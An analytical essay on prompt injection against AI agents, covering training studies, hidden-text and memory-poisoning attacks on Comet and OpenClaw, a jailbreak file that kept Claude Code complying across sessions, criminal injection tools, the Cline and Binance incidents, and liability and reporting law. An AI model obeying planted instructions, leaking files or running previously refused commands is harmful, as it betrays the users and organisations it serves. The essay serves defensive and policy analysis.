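A developer can have heard of prompt injection and still expect it to work like SQL injection. A survey would therefore reveal more by describing Nina's assistant and asking which change would stop the theft than by asking whether developers know the term.

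Surveys on AI governance are a poor substitute for data on what developers know about prompt injection. A company can have a governance policy and no developer who understands injection, or the reverse. Pogorelec cites figures from McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on AI, that put AI adoption at 80% of organisations and AI governance at 10%.

*Aware but Unprepared* (2025) comes closer by examining the gap between what students know about security and how they behave when an AI assistant writes code for them. It began with a survey of 68 students in an undergraduate security class. Of these, 61 had used AI programming tools, and all 61 had at least two years of programming experience. The study covers unsafe code, not injection, and students are not professional developers, but a similar design would suit research on agents. Researchers could ask trained and untrained developers to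 build the same email assistant, then count how many assistants send out a private file when they receive a planted email requesting it.

Such a test matters because quiz scores can mislead. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues reviewed earlier work on security training. They found that people usually scored better on quizzes straight after a course, but several studies found that the gain had gone after four or five months.

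### What phishing training achieved

Researchers have tested security training on office workers far more thoroughly than on developers of AI systems. The usual method is embedded training, in which an employer sends staff a simulated phishing email and shows a lesson to anyone who clicks the link. Ho and colleagues ran a randomised trial of this method. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) trained staff first and tested them later. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) followed one workforce for a year.

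| Study | Employees | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | More than 19,500 in healthcare | Four kinds of training or none, assigned at random, over eight months | Failure rate about 2 percentage points lower with training |
| Rozema and Davis | 12,511 at a financial technology firm | Lectures, lectures with exercises, or none, assigned at random | No significant effect on clicks or reports |
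| *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* | More than 1,300 at one organisation | The workforce over time | Susceptibility 52% lower within six to eight months |

The choice of email mattered much more than the training. In the healthcare trial, 1% to 2% of staff fell for some emails and more than 30% fell for others. At the financial firm, 7.0% clicked on lures that were easy to spot and 15.0% on hard ones. A company that sends easier-to-spot emails each month will see its click rate fall even if nobody learns anything, which is why a trial needs an untrained group.

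This makes the 52% reduction hard to interpret. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* acknowledges that its methods did not remove every confounding factor. It also reports that about 70% of the people who fell for one email did not fall for another, but a similar figure would be likely even if nobody had learned anything. Each person received about ten emails. If everyone had a constant 6.5% chance of clicking on each one, about 73% of those who clicked at all would click only once.

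The negative results also have limits. The untrained group at the financial firm had only 462 people, because the company had to train nearly everyone for compliance reasons. If about 10% of them clicked, the margin of error for the comparison is nearly three percentage points, so an effect as small as the one in the healthcare trial could have gone unnoticed.

Ho and colleagues give two reasons why embedded training does so little. First, only people who click receive the lesson, and in a typical exercise 10% of staff clicked. Second, those who receive it rarely read it. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed fewer than a quarter of them. Staff who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but people willing to finish a lesson may be more careful anyway.

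Some of the benefit may come simply from a reminder. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) tested the components of embedded training separately. According to Ho and colleagues' summary, trained staff did no better than staff who received only an email warning them of consequences if they failed again. A 2017 trial of mindfulness training, which encourages people to pause and think about a request, had a more hopeful result. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) reports that people who took this training were less likely to fall for a simulated phishing email ten days later than those who had learned rules or had no training, though ten days is a short time.

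Employers keep running phishing training partly because insurers and regulators often require it, as the University of Chicago notes. Training on prompt injection could spread for the same reason, whether or not it works.

These trials are only a rough guide to teaching people about prompt injection. They provide little evidence about developers, who make a few design decisions with time to think and colleagues to review them, while an office worker decides about each email in seconds. They are more relevant to warnings and approval prompts, which agent users can also dismiss in seconds.

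### Why users rarely see an injection

People can be taught to recognise phishing emails because they have to read them, but the victim of an indirect injection may never see the injected text. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes a demonstration by the browser maker Brave against Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Brave's researchers hid instructions in white text on a white background and in HTML comments, which browsers don't display. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the hidden instructions could make it take a series of actions on other sites, such as fetching a one-time password from the user's email.

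The text may also be in something the user never opens. Christian Schneider makes this point in *From LLM to agentic AI* about EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft's Copilot. Copilot only had to retrieve the malicious email, so the email did not have to deceive a person. Nina's assistant likewise reads the stranger's email before she does, and she asked for a summary to avoid reading it herself.

Even visible text can show no sign of an attack. An invoice with an attacker's account number looks like any other invoice. Nina sees only the finished summary, so she can't tell that the assistant searched for the payroll file while preparing it.

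Users can still learn something useful, mostly about what to connect to an agent rather than how to spot an attack. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, notes that the more permissions a user grants an agent, the more damage it could do. Nina could decide not to connect the folder that contains the payroll, which would protect her without her having to recognise any attack.

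She can also report odd behaviour. In phishing, a few alert people can protect the rest. At the financial firm, someone reported the email before anyone clicked in 36% to 55% of the combinations of email and training group. *Phish Out of Water* (Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 50,000 Walmart employees, of whom 16.81% reported the simulated email and 7.22% clicked. With an agent, however, the first visible sign may be a message it has already sent, in which case a report helps other users more than it helps the victim.

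### How advice changes as it spreads

Most people learn about official guidance from summaries, which can alter it. In May 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association, published AI-assisted notes on the six-agency guide to agents, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its partner agencies. The notes include two different quotations, attributed to the guide, that rank prompt injection as the chief threat. Neither quotation appears in the guide.

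The guide does not rank injection first. The term appears five times in 28 pages, never as its own risk category. The first category is excessive privileges, which the agencies call "a key concern". A news report cited in the CSA's notes, CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents*, does not support the ranking either. It lists the guide's five risk categories and then mentions that the guide "also flags" prompt injection. The reporter adds that some companies admit the problem may never be solved. One possible explanation is that a person or AI system summarising the article mistook that remark for the agencies' view.

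A website called The Slop then repeated the error, crediting one of the phrases, "the most persistent and difficult-to-fix threat", to the CSA's analysis. It also said that the guide devotes more analysis to injection than to any other threat.

Injection may well be the hardest of these problems to fix, but the false quotation still matters because it changes what a busy manager is likely to do. A manager who believes that six government agencies consider injection the main threat may buy an injection filter, when the guide's first category would have led them to start by checking what the agent can access.

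A summary by the law firm Reed Smith makes a smaller change to the guide's advice. The guide recommends controls wherever information enters or leaves the system, including tool calls, while the summary advises companies to place filters "between the user and the AI". A filter there would check Nina's request but miss the stranger's email, which reaches the model through a tool.

Some summaries are accurate, such as LLRX's *Prompt Injection*, an article for lawyers that quotes the guide's conclusion correctly and repeats OpenAI's own warning that injection remains an open challenge. Anyone can check a quotation in a few seconds by searching the guide for the phrase. The same check would have caught the CSA's error and the earlier headline that attributed "SQL injection of the future" to the NCSC.

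### Safe defaults compared with teaching

A secure default protects even developers who have never taken a course or read a summary. For example, when database tools produce safe queries automatically, a developer does not have to remember to guard against SQL injection each time. Teaching, by contrast, has to succeed with every new developer, and a single lapse can leave a vulnerability.

The six-agency guide recommends both approaches, telling organisations to teach their staff about AI and to configure agents to stop and ask a person when a situation is uncertain. That default can fail if the agent itself judges what is uncertain, because a model that has accepted a planted instruction may not flag it as uncertain. A default set in ordinary code avoids this problem. For example, an email assistant could initially be limited to addresses its owner has used before.

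Safe defaults are harder to supply for agents than for databases. A parameterised query returns the same result as an unsafe one, so the developer gives up almost nothing by using it, but a safe agent does less than an unsafe one. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) states that formal limits on an agent's actions provide strong guarantees but reduce its flexibility. In *The Prompt Injection Problem*, a practitioner's guide, manveerc argues that almost every use people want combines untrusted input, sensitive access and tools. If so, a framework that blocked this combination by default would block most of the products its customers are trying to build.

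Customers can switch to a less restrictive framework or turn the restriction off. The guide includes a scenario in which a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and an attacker later uses that access to approve payments. Suppliers face the same pressure to reduce friction. OpenAI made Lockdown Mode optional, and Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, replacing constant permission prompts.

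A milder default can protect more companies than a strict one because fewer of them turn it off. Suppose 1,000 companies install an email assistant. If it cannot send mail at all by default, 800 of them might turn the restriction off, leaving 200 protected. If it only asks for approval before writing to a new address, perhaps 100 would turn that off, and the other 900 would have some protection against a payroll file going to a stranger. The milder default would not stop the assistant from sending the file to a known address such as Tom's, and it works only if somebody reads the approval request.

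Restrictions that few people notice make the best defaults. An assistant seldom needs to load images from unknown servers, so a supplier can block them for everyone. Permissions that expire when a task ends, which the guide also recommends, cause little trouble if the next task can request them again.

Other decisions depend on the job. The maker of a framework cannot know whether Nina needs access to the payroll, or whether her customers expect automatic replies. Her employer has to decide, and needs to understand the risk to decide well. The Frontier Model Forum recommends tailoring guidance for each group to the parts of the system that group controls. For Nina's assistant, the framework's maker would learn which routes to close by default, her employer's developers would learn which permissions to grant, and Nina would learn which folders to leave unconnected.

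## Attacks in the field and the decision to deploy anyway

Millions of people now let AI agents use their accounts, although no developer can guarantee that the agents will resist prompt injection. Whether this is a reasonable risk depends partly on how often real attackers succeed, and there is little public evidence on that. News reports also tend not to distinguish clearly between a researcher's demonstration, planted text that may never have fooled an agent, and an attack in which someone lost money or data.

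### Demonstrations and real attempts

Many published attacks are demonstrations. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes a controlled test in which one malicious calendar invitation got Perplexity's Comet browser to give up a user's saved passwords. Check Point's own researchers attacked OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. A user with no special privileges sent a series of ordinary chat messages that filled the agent's long-term memory with notes it treated as trusted. The agent then ran a command it had previously refused, opening the computer to remote control. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers found unclaimed references in guidance files for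 AI tools on 120 domains. A criminal could claim one of these references and use it to get agents to install malware.

Real attackers also plant instructions on public web pages. Check Point cites a study that scanned 1.2 billion web addresses and found about 15,300 injections, or one per 78,000 addresses. About 70% were in parts of the page that browsers do not display. Some attackers wanted AI tools to malfunction, and others wanted flattering descriptions of a product. Microsoft found 50 cases of instructions hidden in "Summarize with AI" links by 31 companies. Clicking a link once stored a lasting instruction in the assistant's memory to treat the company as a trusted source. The harm was closer to spam than to theft, because the companies were legitimate businesses trying to skew recommendations.

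Other attempts are criminal. The security company Forcepoint verified ten attempts to commit fraud, destroy data or steal the keys that give programs access to online services. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that another security company, Zscaler, found sites with hidden text meant to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* also documents injections on real web pages.

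Finding instructions planted on a website shows what their writer wanted an agent to do, but not whether any agent did it. Hackread's *Hackers Use Hidden Website Instructions in New Attacks on AI Assistants*, for example, describes one of the sites Forcepoint found as having "tricked" an agent into opening a private administration page, which the planted text alone could not establish.

Attackers also target email filters. In May 2026 Check Point Research described phishing campaigns that put invisible text in messages to get them past AI-powered filters. Limiting the filter's permissions doesn't help, because the attack only needs the filter to let the message through. Employers therefore still need their older phishing defences for messages that get past the filter.

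### The criminal tools reported in August 2026

In July 2026, Proofpoint, which sells email security, found people on closed forums developing and advertising tools for indirect prompt injection, according to its report *Notes from Underground*. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026), published in August, is based on that research. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) gives subscription prices from about $150 a month. Proofpoint expected organisations to see some of the advertised techniques, such as injections in calendar invitations, "in upcoming months".

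These articles therefore amount to one company's observations of a market. An advertisement is evidence that a seller expects buyers, but not that the tool works. According to Check Point, users of earlier chatbots sold for crime, such as WormGPT, found them technically weak, and most serious activity shifted back to other sources of AI, chiefly mainstream commercial models.

### What rose fivefold

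Between March and May 2026, the median rate at which Check Point's detectors flagged long texts rose about fivefold. It approached 1% of observed prompts in May, which implies about 0.2% in March. The share of short texts flagged stayed roughly constant. Long malicious texts usually reach a model through documents and web pages, so Check Point Research concluded that the pattern "suggests" indirect injection is becoming more relevant in practice. Check Point's best-known figure, a roughly fivefold rise in detections of indirect injection, is broader than what it measured.

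False alarms could produce the same pattern. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts will show a 1% detection rate even if nobody is attacking. Check Point notes that prompts included more web pages and documents as companies adopted agents, and a detector may wrongly flag long, unfamiliar texts more often. New customers, or customers testing their own defences, could also have raised the rate.

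Check Point has a commercial interest in the finding. In a post to customers about the growth of indirect attacks, it offered to show them how it secures agents. The figure may still be right, but a count of attacks that analysts had confirmed by hand would be stronger evidence.

| Source | What it counted | Out of | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check Point's detectors | Long texts flagged as malicious, approaching 1% in May | Prompts the company observed | How many were real attacks |
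| Study cited by Check Point | About 15,300 planted injections | 1.2 billion web addresses | How many fooled an agent |
| Microsoft | 50 cases from 31 companies | No total, so no rate | How many users' assistants changed their advice |
| Forcepoint | 10 verified cases | No total, so no rate | Whether anyone lost anything |
| Proofpoint | Tools advertised on criminal forums | No total, so no rate | Whether the tools work |

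### Confirmed harm

Few public cases of damage have been traced to prompt injection. One of the clearest is from February 2026 and involved Cline, a coding agent whose developers used an AI system to sort bug reports. The researcher Adnan Khan had found that text in a bug report could hijack that system and expose the credentials for publishing Cline's software. By his account, someone else then used his technique to get the credentials. The attacker published an altered version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, and people downloaded this version about 4,000 times. OpenClaw is not malware, but the attacker could have installed malware the same way.

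The evidence of harm from jailbreaks is stronger. Check Point describes a campaign in which one person used commercial AI to break into nine Mexican government agencies and run more than 5,000 automated commands. The attacker pasted hacking instructions into a file that Claude Code reads at the start of every session, and so did not have to jailbreak the model again each time. Criminals now sell ready-made files of this kind.

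Check Point also analysed messages between members of The Gentlemen, a ransomware group with more than 330 published victims by May 2026. They discussed running a model on their own machines but admitted they did not know how. They mainly wanted to know which commercial model had the weakest safeguards. This supports the earlier concern that one developer's strong safeguards may only send attackers to a competitor.

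Some attacks on people who use agents involve no prompt injection. In a campaign called ClawHavoc, criminals put 44 malicious add-ons for OpenClaw into an online store. People downloaded them more than 12,500 times, and each download installed ordinary malware that steals passwords.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 thieves took $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by using one of its own AI tools. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) gives the sequence from Binance's initial report:

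1. In June, a developer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets, which hold its cryptocurrency, downloaded a tool that hackers had tampered with. Binance replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the breach had exposed the roles of people on the team.
2. In September, a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, downloaded malicious code after interviewing with a fictitious company.
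3. On 20 October, the attackers used a compromised computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' computers.
4. On 29 October, they used one of those computers, with credentials stolen from the other developer, to run the script that started the theft.

Binance's explanation does not identify prompt injection as the attackers' method. The attackers already controlled an employee's computer, so they may have used that employee's account to give the tool orders. They could instead have used indirect injection against other engineers' agents.

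Ori Segal, who runs a security company, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that only the AI tool was new and that none of the other steps required a model. He listed an overly broad deployment permission among the conventional weaknesses. Least privilege would have mattered regardless of how the attackers controlled the tool, because a tool without access to other engineers' computers could not have helped take them over.

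### Why companies do not wait for a fix

Customers want agents that can act for them. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026 and on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. A Dot connected to a mailbox has all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. Meta's competing agent, Muse, gained more than 10 million users in the US and Canada in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

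A developer that held its agent back until somebody solved prompt injection would immediately lose these customers to competitors, and nobody could see the thefts it had prevented. Customers may also soon get agents without asking for them. Check Point reports that Microsoft announced plans to build agents into Windows, with a full rollout in late 2026.

In some workplaces, nobody formally decides to deploy AI. Check Point found that organisations used an average of ten AI applications a month, many without official approval.

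The lack of visible losses makes waiting even harder to justify. A rough calculation shows how real attacks could go unnoticed. Suppose ten million agents each read 20 web pages a day, and these pages contain injections as often as those in the study of 1.2 billion addresses. Suppose also that 0.2% of the injections succeed, the single-attempt rate for Claude Opus 5 on one benchmark. The number of hijackings a day would be

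10,000,000 × 20 × (1 / 78,000) × 0.002 ≈ 5

Five hijackings a day among ten million users would attract little attention, especially if most only promoted a product. But the number could rise quickly, because criminals can put their text on the pages agents visit most, and many agents run on models that are easier to hijack.

Victims may also keep quiet. Segal points out that an employee who ran malicious code from a fake job interview has a personal reason not to report it, since that would mean admitting to job hunting on a company laptop. He advises employers to promise in advance not to punish anyone for such a report. He had no information that this reluctance delayed anything at Binance.

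### When nothing goes wrong

Rehberger argues in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025) that uneventful use makes unsafe practice seem normal. The phrase "normalization of deviance" comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster. Space shuttles had returned safely despite damage to their booster rocket seals, and NASA gradually came to accept the damage. In January 1986 a seal failed and seven astronauts died. Rehberger sees a similar drift in companies that let agents act on unreliable output, reduce human checks as long as nothing bad happens, and treat the absence of a successful attack as proof of security.

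The arithmetic supports him where attacks are rare. Suppose Nina's assistant has read 1,000 emails from strangers without a leak, and one such email in 10,000 is malicious. The chance that it has not yet met a single attack is

0.9999^1000 ≈ 90%

Her employer would therefore probably have recorded no incidents even if the assistant obeyed every malicious email. After 100,000 emails, the assistant would have received about ten attacks. A record without leaks would be some evidence of protection, but it would rule out only success rates above roughly 30%, at the 95% confidence level. It would also be weak evidence unless the employer's logs could reveal a leak.

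Rehberger is arguing about what people may conclude from a quiet period, not predicting how large the losses will be. A company is not making the mistake he describes if it reduces human checks because it has moved an agent's limits into ordinary code and tested them.

### How far the comparison with fraud goes

OpenAI's comparison with online scams can serve as a reply to Rehberger, since people accept some fraud as long as they can bear the losses. By the same reasoning, an agent that can spend at most $50 a week on groceries could be a reasonable purchase even if someone occasionally hijacks it.

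Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, doubts that the trade-off makes sense for everyday users yet. In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), he says agents first need much clearer boundaries on what they may do and whose instructions they should follow. The grocery agent has one such boundary, unlike an agent with full access to a user's email and bank account.

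Fraud is also manageable partly because someone who can reduce it often has to pay for it. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most people tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, so both have a reason to stop suspicious payments. Agent developers have no comparable general duty to refund users whose agents are hijacked.

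Leaked information is a harder problem than lost money because nobody can refund it. Losses from agents could also arrive all at once, since one attack may work on every copy of a model. Suppose ten million users each have a 0.1% chance per year of losing $500. The expected total is $5 million a year. If the losses are independent, the actual total will stay close to that figure, and a company can budget for it. If a single attack would hit every user, the expected total is the same, but most years cost nothing and one year in a thousand costs $5 billion.

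### Who pays for a hijacked agent

Users, employers or the people whose data leaks usually bear the loss first. Binance has said it is repaying all the customers the thieves stole from, but a smaller company might not be able to. Developers limit their own exposure through their terms. OpenAI's standard warranties, for example, don't cover its "Elevated Risk" features. A developer that keeps the revenue from a risky feature and bears little of the loss has less reason to restrict it.

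Business customers can try to change this by contract. The Korean lawyer 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, advises companies to agree with their AI suppliers on how soon the supplier must report an incident, which records it must hand over, who fixes flaws, and how the two will share damages. A large bank may be able to negotiate such terms, but someone paying $20 a month for a personal agent has to accept the standard ones.

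A contract cannot remove the customer's own legal duties. 이 explains that under Korean data protection law, a company that processes personal data must protect it and supervise any outside supplier it uses, however well known. A hijacking does not automatically make the company liable. Liability would depend on whether its precautions matched the risk, and whether excessive permissions or weak controls made the damage worse. If courts ask these questions, companies have a financial reason to adopt least privilege and to record what an agent read and who approved its actions.

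Insurers could demand similar controls, just as many already require multi-factor authentication before they sell cyber cover. But it is uncertain whether existing policies would pay. In 2016, a US appeals court ruled that the oil company Apache's computer fraud cover did not apply after a false email led its staff to pay criminals. In 2018, another appeals court ruled that the software company Medidata's cover did apply to payments prompted by forged emails. The policies and facts differed, but a payment by an agent that has read a false invoice would raise much the same question of whether the cover applies. Insurers also dislike losses that strike many customers at once, so they may exclude hijacked agents or cap the cover, which would at least put a visible price on the risk.

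### Whether incident-reporting laws apply

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models, which the law defines by the computing power used in training, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. The law covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury;
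- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A stranger's email that made Nina's assistant send out the payroll would meet neither threshold. Her employer would not have to report it in any case, because the reporting duty falls on the model's developer.

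Even the Binance theft does not clearly qualify as catastrophic, although it exceeded the financial threshold. The provision on cyberattacks and theft applies only if a frontier model acted without meaningful human oversight and contributed materially to the loss. People planned the Binance attack, and the public account does not establish which model the internal tool used or how much it did on its own.

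New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that it will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The Act largely follows California's definition of these incidents, so it would not cover an ordinary injection either. Reports under the two laws can reveal disasters involving the most powerful models, but they will not show how many email assistants are hijacked.

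Older privacy laws are more likely to apply. European employers generally have 72 hours to tell a regulator about a personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. US states have their own notification laws, which would often cover a payroll file with Social Security numbers. But an employer could accurately report Nina's case as a file sent to the wrong person, and regulators might never learn that planted text had caused it. Regulators could start counting such cases by asking on their breach forms whether an AI system took the action and whether it had first read text from an outsider.
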